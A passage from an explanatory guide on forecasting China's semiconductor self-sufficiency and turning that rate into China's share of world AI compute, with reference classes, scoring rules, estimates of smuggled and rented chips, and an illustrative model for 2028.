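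One Chinese series has come close to the required pace. Li cites estimates by the brokerage China Securities that the domestic share of chipmaking equipment rose from 4.91% in 2018 to 19.92% in 2023, which means its odds grew 37% a year. But that share started near zero, and export controls were pushing fabs to switch suppliers.

### Choose a reference class of past targets

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to help predict its result. Four of the Made in China 2025 goals covered products in which Chinese firms started far behind. The goals were too high by 33 percentage points for chips, 34 for chipmaking equipment, 47 for machine tools and 18 for robots. Subtracting the average miss of 33 points from 80% gives 47%, and the smallest and largest misses give 62% and 33%.

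None of the four goals was met, and Europe also missed its 2013 production target, so the record is zero successes in five. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one success and one failure to the record, which gives a 1 in 7 chance of success, or 14%. This is probably too high for the 80% goal, which requires a gain of 47 points in six years. China gained 34 points in nine years on the robot goal, which called for 52 in ten.

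The forecast depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Blaugher and Gordon judged that China met most of its targets in about half of the plan's sectors, so a forecaster who included ships and electric vehicles could give the 80% goal about even odds. Those sectors should be left out because the size of past misses depended on how far behind Chinese firms started. The forecaster should write down a rule for which sectors to include before looking at the results.

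Sometimes the class has only one member. For EUV lithography it is ASML, and Low and colleagues estimated China's timetable from its history in two ways:

- **By industry.** It took 23 years to get from the first industry consortium for EUV in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. China's effort began in 2015 or 2021, depending on what counts, which gives 2038 or 2044.
- **By product.** The Shenzhen prototype of 2025 resembles ASML's demonstration machines of 2006–2008, which came 12–14 years before that production. This gives 2037–2039.

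Both rely on the same company, so their agreement adds little evidence. The same methods give a range of 2032–2038 for when Chinese immersion machines will be used in large-scale 7 nm production, which matters for the policy forecasts below.

### Forecast production and demand separately

A future rate depends on how much faster domestic sales grow than demand:

rate in 2030 = rate in 2024 × (1 + sales growth)⁶ ÷ (1 + demand growth)⁶

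To get from 33% to 80%, Chinese firms' sales would have to outgrow demand by about 16% a year. If demand grew 8% a year, sales would need to grow 25% a year.

| Growth in domestic sales | Demand grows 5% a year | Demand grows 8% | Demand grows 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% a year | 51% | 43% | 35% |
| 16% a year | 60% | 51% | 41% |
| 20% a year | 74% | 62% | 50% |
| 25% a year | 94% | 79% | 64% |

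The official count of chips made in China, which Wang reports, grew 16% a year from 2015 to 2025, but only about 13% a year after 2020. If sales grow at 16% and demand at 8%, the self-sufficiency rate would be 51% in 2030.

This is a rough guide, because units are a poor measure of value and the count includes foreign-owned fabs. Faster growth is also possible. According to TrendForce, the China head of the industry association SEMI expects the country's share of the world's mature-node capacity to rise from 25% in 2024 to 42% in 2028. China's capacity would have to outgrow the world total by 14% a year to reach that share, though this covers only cheaper chips.

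Results from 2026 show why the two parts need separate forecasts. Zhang (2026) reports in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* that the memory maker CXMT had third-quarter revenue of $17.8 billion, 613% more than a year earlier, because of higher output and prices. If CXMT kept up that pace for a year and sold everything in China, its revenue would equal 16% of the Chinese memory market that Omdia forecasts for 2026. The same calculation for a year earlier gives 8%. CXMT's revenue grew sevenfold, but this share only doubled because the market grew too.

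The boom also changes the outlook for IC Insights' 2022 forecast of $58.2 billion of chip production in China in 2026, which looked far too high based on the 2025 figures. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) reports record third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion for SMIC. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, CXMT and SMIC alone will have taken in about $60 billion since April. The forecast would then have been too low in dollars, largely because of a rise in memory prices that IC Insights did not predict.

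Some of the extra production is exported and shouldn't count as domestic supply. Xinhua's *China's foreign trade growth picks up pace on stellar imports* (2026) reports that the value of China's chip exports rose 101.9% in the first ten months of 2026.

### Split on policy

Limits on China's chip imports, whether set by Washington or Beijing, have so far mostly affected AI chips, which are a small part of the market. Bernstein puts China's AI chip market at $27.6 billion in 2025, about 15% of TechInsights' estimate of the whole Chinese chip market and 7% of Omdia's. If the domestic share of AI chips rises from 34% to 80%, the overall self-sufficiency rate rises by 3 to 7 percentage points. Letting Nvidia back in would lower the rate by a similar amount but have little effect on Chinese factories. In *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* (2026), Oxford Economics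 expects the effect on China's chip production to be insignificant.

A bar on foreign chips of all kinds would have a much larger effect. If demand in 2024 is 100 units, Chinese firms supply 33. At the growth rates above, demand in 2030 would be 159 units, of which Chinese firms would supply 80 and foreign firms 78.

| Cut in foreign supply | Foreign supply | Total supply | Chinese share of supply | Chinese share of demand |
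|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 159 | 51% | 51% |
| Half | 39 | 120 | 67% | 51% |
| Three-quarters | 20 | 100 | 80% | 51% |

If China lost three-quarters of its foreign supply, it could therefore reach 80% on Nikkei's definition without making any more chips. Its buyers would then be 37% short of what they wanted.

Tighter controls on equipment would lower the 2030 rate, but only moderately, because machines already in the fabs would keep running. Chinese fabs can still import one of ASML's older immersion machines, the NXT:1980Di. Low and colleagues note that a bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, seeks to end those imports. If it succeeded, China could not expand its 7 nm lines much until its own machines were ready, which Low and colleagues estimate will be after 2030. Mature lines would be affected less, because Chinese toolmakers already supply about a third of the equipment at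 the country's fabs.

### Set the width from past errors

IC Insights' three five-year forecasts are the best record for setting the width of the forecast range. The forecast rises were 5.2, 5.0 and 3.5 points, and the errors averaged roughly half the forecast rise. The 51% forecast implies a rise of 18 points, which suggests a typical error of 8 or 9 points.

If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range extends about 1.6 times the average error on each side, or 14 points here. IC Insights' forecasts were all too high and the past targets point to 47%, so a centre of 50% is reasonable, with a range of 36–64%. The crowd forecast of SMIC's revenue share had a similarly wide range, 21–53%, for a period more than three years ahead.

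Three overlapping forecasts provide almost no evidence about rare outcomes, though. A bell curve would put the chance of reaching 80% below 1%, but the table uses 3% to allow for surprises and for the possibility that Nikkei's next source counts more generously.

### The estimate for 2030

These numbers are this reference's own estimate, on Nikkei's basis. The chances in the second column are judgements.

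| Policy up to 2030 | Chance of this policy | Central forecast | 80% range | Chance of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and tools restricted about as now | 60% | 50% | 36–64% | 3% |
| Chips as now, tools much tighter | 30% | 44% | 31–57% | 1% |
| Most foreign chips barred, tools as now | 4% | 73% | 57–89% | 30% |
| Most foreign chips barred, tools much tighter | 6% | 67% | 50–84% | 15% |
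| All cases combined | 100% | 49% | 35–66% | 4% |

On this basis, China has about a 4% chance of reaching 80% self-sufficiency by 2030. If Beijing or other governments keep most foreign chips out of China, that chance rises to about 20% and the central forecast from 48% to about 70%.

The 10% chance of a broad import bar is the weakest input. Controls since 2019 have targeted particular customers, advanced chips and equipment. A broad bar would also stop the Chinese factories that assemble much of the world's electronics, so governments would probably impose one only in a crisis such as a war over Taiwan. If the chance of a broad bar were 30%, the chance of reaching 80% self-sufficiency would be about 8%.

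The chance of reaching 80% by 2030 also depends on the measure. At its past pace, Wei's rate would rise from about half in 2025 to 66% in 2030, so a 15% chance of 80% seems fair. Wei co-wrote the paper behind the goal, so a claim of success could well use his measure. On Goldman's measure, the chance is below 1%. The bank forecasts 37%, and the result would be about 26% if it overestimates the gain by as much as IC Insights did. Li (2026), in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*, reports a forecast of only 66% self-sufficiency in advanced nodes by 2035, five years after the deadline.

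### Record, update and score

The record should contain the date, the definition, the forecast for each policy and the reasons. Joseph Matveyenko, who had the best accuracy score in a RAND tournament, says in the same interview that a mentor advised him to start from the base rate and update from there. He updates in steps, so if news suggests that a probability should go from 20% to 80%, he may first move a third of the way, to 40%. This protects against overreacting to a headline. But if a forecaster already knows that the next two steps will be upward, the current forecast is too low and should be raised now.

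The Brier score measures a probability forecast. For a yes-or-no question it is:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives the 80% goal a 4% chance and another gives it 30%.

| Forecast | Score if China misses | Score if China succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.002 | 0.92 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
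| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the true chance is 4%, the first forecaster can expect an average score of 0.04 and the second 0.11. Forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe, but it takes dozens of questions to show who is better.

For a range, the interval score adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing it:

interval score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance outside the range

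Here α is the share of results that should fall outside the range. For an 80% range α is 0.2, so each point by which a result misses the range adds 10 to the score. A result inside the range adds no penalty. Lower scores are again better.

| Range for 2030 | Width | Score if the rate is 50% | Score if the rate is 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–66% | 31 | 31 | 31 + 10 × 6 = 91 |
| 45–55% | 10 | 10 | 10 + 10 × 17 = 180 |

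The narrow range scores better than the wide one if the result is near the middle, but much worse otherwise. A forecaster who claims more precision than the evidence supports will score worse on average over many questions.

### How forecasting platforms have done on Chinese chips

Forecasting platforms have asked many questions about Chinese chips, but none seems to have asked directly about China's self-sufficiency rate. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, now closed, resolved several related questions. Most had more than two possible answers, such as five price bands. For those questions, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors for every answer, so the worst possible score is 2. The last column shows the score from giving every answer the same probability.

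| Question | Crowd's probability for what happened | Brier score | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China in 2022 | 91% | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| US chip exports to China in 2022 | 71% | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| China's chip imports in 2022 | 36% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| China's chip-equipment imports in 2021 | 13% | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| New US controls on a list of Chinese chipmakers | 64% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| SMIC added to a US trade blacklist by a set date | 82% | 0.06 | 0.50 |

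The crowd's average score was 0.34, against 0.73 for equal odds. But some of that skill came from late information. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many integrated circuit (IC) units will China produce in 2022?* (2022) stayed open until 1 January 2023, when most of the year's monthly figures were already public. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports* (2021) and the question on China's chip imports closed on the same day. A no-change forecast of chip output would also have been right, since 2021's output of 359.4 billion chips was in the same band as 2022's.

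The equipment question is the best test of foresight because it closed ten months before the end of the year it covered. The crowd put 75% on imports of $20–40 billion, but the result was $40–50 billion (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2020)). The crowd also underestimated chip imports. An earlier forecast of $325 billion for 2021 (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2021)) was below the $350 billion that Nikkei reports for 2020. The forecasters made it before the 2020 data came out, which shows that an out-of-date baseline can cause an error that has nothing to do with their judgement.

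Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have estimated the chance that a Chinese fab will reach volume production at several nodes before 2030 (*Will a Chinese fab achieve volume production*). In October 2024, they gave a 98% chance for 5 nm or below, 81% for 3 nm and 28% for 2 nm. About a year later, the figures were 99%, 91% and 50%. The 5 nm figure is hard to reconcile with TechInsights' finding that SMIC's newest process is clearly less dense than TSMC's 5 nm, unless forecasters expect the question to accept a looser definition of the node.

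Another Metaculus forecast looks too high. The crowd gave a 70% chance that a Chinese foundry would have at least 20% of the world market before 2033, although SMIC had 5.4% in mid-2026 and its share had been falling. Metaculus' *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (2023) stood at 85%, which is compatible with Low and colleagues' much later date for large-scale production because the question only requires a firm to market a machine.

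Few people answer these questions, and only eight forecast SMIC's quarterly shipments for 2024 in DerMannOhneEigenschaften (2023), *How many 8"-equivalent wafers will SMIC ship in each quarter of 2024?* The closest match to the 80% goal is a play-money market on Manifold, reproduced in Mantic's *In what year will China establish a domestic semiconductor supply chain*. Traders bet on when China will have a chip supply chain that sanctions can't hurt, including volume production at 5 nm with competitive yields. They put the chance of this happening before 2030 at 14%, which seems high for a test arguably harder than reaching an 80% share.

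A panel of experts may forecast more accurately than a crowd, but the evidence is limited. RAND compared the two on Chinese lithography and found the panel slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026). The study covered two machines, and only the deadline for the immersion machine has passed, so the comparison can rest on only one result.

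### When nothing like this has happened before

A fair objection to reference classes is that China's situation is new. No earlier target combined equipment controls, a domestic AI boom and this much state money. The third round of China's national chip fund, set up in 2024, has planned capital of $47.5 billion, more than the $39 billion in US manufacturing subsidies. AI tools may also speed up engineering, a benefit no earlier country had. Low and colleagues call this possible speedup a large source of uncertainty. Forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power by relying too much on the past, and the Chinese share of AI chips rose far faster than any earlier trend in chips.

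The earlier targets also had large subsidies, so the historical growth rate of 16% a year already reflects them. A forecaster who predicts 25% has to explain why the next round of subsidies will work much better than the last. Export controls on chips raise the self-sufficiency rate, but controls on equipment hold it down. A reference class is only a starting point, and writing down each adjustment lets readers dispute it.

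The AI chip case does show that one part of a broad class can change faster than the class as a whole. It did so because governments blocked the competing product, and the forecasts above treat that blocking as a separate policy. If Chinese firms gained 8 points in a year while foreign chips were freely available, the historical pace would no longer be a good guide, and the forecast should rise sharply.

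## Turn a self-sufficiency rate into a share of world AI compute

A country's self-sufficiency rate in AI chips doesn't depend on how much the rest of the world buys, so the rate can rise while the country's share of world AI compute falls. In the invented example below, the world buys 2.5 times as much new compute in the second year as in the first, while the country's output doubles and its imports fall by half.

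| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New compute sold worldwide | 100 | 250 |
| Made by the country's own firms | 4 | 8 |
| Imported | 4 | 2 |
| Country's total | 8 | 10 |
| Self-sufficiency rate | 50% | 80% |
| Share of the world's new compute | 8% | 4% |

The growth rate in the example is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A country whose supply grows more slowly is losing share, whatever its self-sufficiency rate.

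### The conversion formula

Getting from chip production to a share of world compute takes four calculations:

new compute = number of chips × performance of each, relative to a reference chip

stock = last year's stock still in use + domestic chips + legal imports + smuggled chips

usable compute = stock × share installed and powered × efficiency + compute rented abroad

share of world compute = the country's usable compute ÷ the world's usable compute

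The self-sufficiency rate is used in the second line. If it measures compute and counts every chip that reaches the country, dividing domestic output by the rate gives the total new compute the country obtained. For example, a rate of 50% and domestic output of 4 units imply a total of 8 units. Without a figure for domestic output, the rate can't be converted into a share of world compute.

### From chips to computing power

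The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Analysts compare chips by total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the US export rules. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

MAC_TOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because each step is two operations, and b is the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. An Ascend 950 does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 8,000. The H100 does about twice as many, so one Ascend 950 is about 0.5 H100-equivalents, while the older Ascend 910C is about 0.8.

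These ratios reproduce the total in Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.8 | 344,000 |
| Ascend 950, all versions | 1,070,000 | 0.5 | 535,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | 0.6 | about 880,000 |

Huawei's computing power therefore grows by 40–50% in 2026, about half as fast as its unit sales. The average Nvidia chip sold in 2026 has about as much computing power as 3.9 H100s.

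Memory bandwidth is another reasonable measure besides TPP. When a model writes its answer one piece at a time, the chip often waits for data, so bandwidth matters more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), could make about 0.5% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 1% in 2028 measured by computing power, or 1.4% and 3.2% measured by memory bandwidth. The gap is smaller in bandwidth because bandwidth improves more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that it has doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years on Nvidia's data-centre chips, while 16-bit computing performance has doubled every 1.4 years.

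Software also affects a chip's performance. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, although it has 80% of the H100's TPP, according to McGuire. That suggests the 910C delivers about 75% as much performance per unit of TPP. One test of one chip is weak evidence for a general discount, and the right discount depends on the task. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even with Huawei's engineers on site. It also thinks Chinese developers could close part of the gap, because the chip shortage gives them a strong reason to improve the software.

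A self-sufficiency rate measured by value also needs to be corrected for differences in computing power per dollar. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, Nvidia's B300 gives about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as the Ascend 950DT. If a country spends 80% of its chip budget on the Ascend and 20% on B300s, domestic chips supply only 54% of its new compute.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

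Del Sozzo and colleagues write that the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and should drop to 2.2% in 2027. The figures come from McGuire's article, which gives them as a generous case for Huawei. In McGuire's main case, Huawei makes under 3% as much computing power as Nvidia, falling to 1% by 2027. The paper doesn't mention this, so McGuire's high estimate looks like a central one. These percentages compare computing power. By number of chips, the generous case for 2025 has Huawei making 800,000 to Nvidia's 4.5 million, or 18%.

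Huawei did make about 800,000 chips in 2025, so the 5.3% holds up reasonably well. McGuire's 2026 figures can be compared with Epoch AI's September estimate.

| For 2026 | McGuire, main case | McGuire, generous case | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Huawei, H100-equivalents | 0.65 million* | 1.3 million* | 0.88 million |
| Nvidia chips | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
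| Nvidia, H100-equivalents | about 33 million* | about 33 million* | 23 million |
| Huawei as a share of Nvidia | 2%* | about 4% | 3.8% |

The starred figures are calculations. Huawei's use the performance ratios above. Nvidia's are based on McGuire's remark that 3 million H200s, each worth about one H100, would be roughly 9% of Nvidia's 2026 output.

The generous case overestimated Huawei by almost 50% and Nvidia by more than 40%. Its ratio was still about right because the errors in the numerator and denominator cancelled, as they did in IC Insights' forecast of the self-sufficiency rate. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share at no more than 6% even at the extremes of its ranges.

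The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a lower estimate. It expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000–160,000 B300s in 2026, or 1–2% of US output, as Feith reports for the Hudson Institute. Epoch AI's 880,000 H100-equivalents would be about 250,000 B300s. Without the 950PR, which doesn't use HBM, the figure would be about 140,000, which is within the Institute for Progress's range. The two groups may disagree mainly about whether the 950PR counts as advanced.

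The 2.2% forecast for 2027 can't be checked yet, but a decline looks likely. Huawei's stock of foreign HBM should run out in 2026, and with only Chinese memory, its output would stay near 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Epoch AI also tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as it can get at home. That would take more than $40 billion of memory and raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

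More memory will help Huawei less over time, because Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte should grow. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte as Huawei's. By 2028 Nvidia should have 11 times as much usable HBM and do 9 times as much computing per gigabyte. Multiplying the two ratios for each year gives a total computing gap of almost 200 times in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

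The ratio is also a poor substitute for a national share because it compares only Huawei with Nvidia. By McGuire's rough figures for 2025, Google's chips equalled 34% of Nvidia's output. Cambricon would add 12% to Huawei's if it made 300,000 chips. Including both companies lowers the ratio from 5.3% to 4.4%. Google's chip output has since grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice Huawei's output for the whole year.

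### From yearly sales to the installed stock

Models run on all the chips that still work, including those from earlier years. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This is faster than the 2.5-fold growth in new sales, partly because the period includes 2023, when new sales grew about sixfold. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow to that rate.

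When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, ageing hardly affects the stock, because chips more than three years old make up only about 6% of all the compute ever sold. In a country where sales grow 1.5-fold a year, they make up 30%. Such a country loses a much larger share of its stock when it retires old chips, so it has a reason to keep them running longer.

Installation delays work the other way, so shares based on sales slightly understate the slower-growing country's position. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* database notes that delivered chips may take time to come online. If that takes six months, a country whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year is running about 63% of the compute it has bought, compared with 82% for one with 1.5-fold growth.

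### Imports, smuggling and rental

Legal imports have added less to China's compute than expected. Chinese companies had allegedly ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, but Nvidia has shipped only small batches. McGuire estimated that 3 million H200s would have given China more compute in 2026 than its own factories could supply in any year before 2028 or 2029.

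Smuggling has probably been a larger source. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval). The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, so the low end is fairly solid, but the rest is an inference about undetected smuggling.

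Two later pieces of evidence support a substantial figure for smuggled chips. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $30,000 a chip, the difference would pay for about 100,000 H200s, or fewer if it also covered the other server parts. In December 2026, Nanos, Patel and Sherman wrote in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre needs roughly twice the power of its chips. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole data centres full of H100s, it comes to about 1.1 million chips. If it covers only the chips, the number doubles, and newer models would provide more computing power for the same electricity. Even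 1.1 million is well above Epoch AI's median, though it may include chips smuggled in 2026.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and this is the least certain source. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a 2026 post, estimates that they rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper estimate is nearly half of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide since 2022. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and US-based providers hold about 16 million of the 20 million.

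The United States has started to close some of these routes. A rule of 31 May 2026 requires licences for chip purchases by Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, according to Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*. A Chinese subsidiary in Singapore would therefore need a licence to buy chips, but the rule as described does not cover renting them from a foreign owner. Nanos and colleagues list the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud access, among the pending bills.

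When a Chinese company rents a server in Virginia, China's usable compute rises and everyone else's falls, but the world total doesn't change. An analyst who adds the server to China's stock without subtracting it from America's counts it twice.

### Power and utilisation

Only differences between countries matter at this step. If every country leaves a tenth of its chips idle, all the shares stay the same.

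McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation, so power is more likely to limit the United States. Efficiency probably favours the United States. Large training runs need thousands of chips working together, and chips sit idle while they wait for data from one another. Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system connects up to 8,192, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But the speed between two chips in Huawei's system depends on how far apart they are, and Epoch AI says Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge the result.

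Compute spread across many small sites is also less useful for training than the same amount in one place. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### Who has the compute now

Epoch AI's newest estimate is based on customs records and the fact that Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips. It puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States, about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself, and the remaining 18% in other countries. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, almost twice its share by computing power.

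Other estimates of China's share differ mostly in what they count.

| Estimate | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones, at the end of 2025 | just over 5% |
| The same, plus Epoch AI's median for smuggling | Chips owned or smuggled | 8–9% |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | Chips in China, including Chinese-made ones, since 2022 | about 10% |
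| ChinaTalk | Chips in China plus compute rented abroad | 14% (9–24%) |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which adds that the Chinese share has fallen over time. The last comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The article estimates that China can use 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The percentages in the table are these figures divided by 20 million, though the article rounds the share to an eighth. A companion ChinaTalk article based its estimate on what Chinese companies need instead of what they bought, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Its author did not know the first result beforehand, but warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

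Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

All these databases have gaps that affect China more than the United States. Epoch AI's sales data cover Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so they miss Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit and other Chinese designers. The missing designers supplied about half of the AI chips that Chinese companies shipped in 2025, though many of their chips were weak. The sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2024 for Huawei. Data centre counts are no better. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

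### An illustrative model for 2028

The model below estimates China's share of world AI compute at the end of 2028. The inputs are judgements based on the evidence above, and the result is an illustration, not a published forecast.

The calculation starts with a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The stock grew 3.3-fold that year, so about 14 million were new, and 2.5-fold growth in sales would add 35 million in 2026. Nvidia's 23 million would be two-thirds of that, which seems reasonable. After 2026, the middle case uses growth of 2.1-fold a year, the pace in Epoch AI's forecast of Nvidia's output. "Low" and "high" refer to China's share, so faster world growth is in the low column.

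| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in world sales, 2027–28 | 2.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Compute in China, end of 2025 (millions) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Chinese-made chips, 2026–28 (millions) | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Efficiency of those chips relative to Nvidia's | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| Legal imports, 2026–28 (millions) | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Smuggled chips, 2026–28 (millions) | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
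| Rented abroad, share of world compute | 0.5% | 2% | 6% |

All amounts are in H100-equivalents. The low case for Chinese output roughly follows Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei on domestic memory. The high case assumes that Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2027, as in McGuire's generous case, and twice that in 2028, and that other designers add almost half as much as Huawei. The high case for rented compute is far below today's upper estimate because Chinese firms have to pay for the compute they rent. McGuire reports that US cloud companies were already investing seven times as much as Chinese ones.

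In the middle case the calculation is:

China's own compute = 1.9 + 5 × 0.75 + 0.5 + 2 = 8.15 million

World compute = 20 + 35 × (1 + 2.1 + 2.1²) = 283 million

Share = 8.15 ÷ 283 + 2% = 4.9%

The share is 1.6% with every input at its low value and 16% with every input at its high value. Both results are unlikely, because all the inputs would have to be at the same extreme at once. Changing one input at a time shows which ones affect the share most.

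| Input changed | Share with low value | Share with high value |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 3.4% | 8.9% |
| Chinese-made chips | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| Smuggled chips | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| World growth | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Legal imports | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Efficiency | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| Starting stock | 4.7% | 5.2% |

Rental has about three times as much effect on the spread as any other input. This result depends partly on the ranges chosen, but using the published range for rental would make its effect even larger. Better data on cloud customers would therefore improve a forecast of China's compute more than better data on SMIC's yield.

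If each pair of low and high values is an 80% range and the inputs vary independently, the combined range is about 3–9%. The inputs aren't fully independent, because the same US policy affects imports, smuggling and rental. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement, and considers a middle path more likely. A transactional policy would raise both imports and rental but leave less reason to smuggle.

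Chip retirement and power shortages change the results modestly. Excluding every chip sold before 2026 lowers the middle estimate from 4.9% to 4.4%. If power shortages left a fifth of the compute outside China idle, the share of the world's usable compute inside China would rise from 2.9% to 3.6%.

In the middle case, Chinese firms supply 5 million of the 7.5 million H100-equivalents added in China, a self-sufficiency rate of 67%. If imports and smuggling stopped completely, the rate would rise to 100%, but the share of world compute inside China would fall from 2.9% to 2.0%. That share was about 9% at the end of 2025.

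### Earlier predictions of compute shares

Few published forecasts of a country's compute share have reached their target date. The clearest case is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It forecast that China would have about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute in mid-2026, from smuggled chips, older imports and domestic production. Epoch AI's figure for roughly the same sources is about 10%, so the forecast was about 2 points too high, a small error given the uncertainty about smuggling. The forecast was also made only a little over a year ahead, and the share changes slowly.

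The scenario's separate compute forecast had China still significantly behind in 2027, according to a comment on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* that appears to be by one of its writers. That forecast is on course to be right. The commenter thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030 if it masters EUV lithography.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025) has also held up, although one of its inputs was probably far too low. It used a reported figure of 200,000 Ascend chips for 2024, while Patel and colleagues later estimated 507,000. The gap with Nvidia was so large that doubling Huawei's output made little difference to the conclusion.

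China's own target is harder to assess. The national computing network that Beijing launched in 2022 aimed for more than 300 exaflops by 2025, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, but the difficulty of the target depends on the precision of those operations. If they are 16-bit, 300,000 H100s would be enough, and China had about six times that much compute by the end of 2025. If they are 64-bit, which scientific computing uses and AI chips handle slowly, the target would be far more demanding. The network also pools many kinds of computer, so counting AI chips alone can't show whether China met the target.
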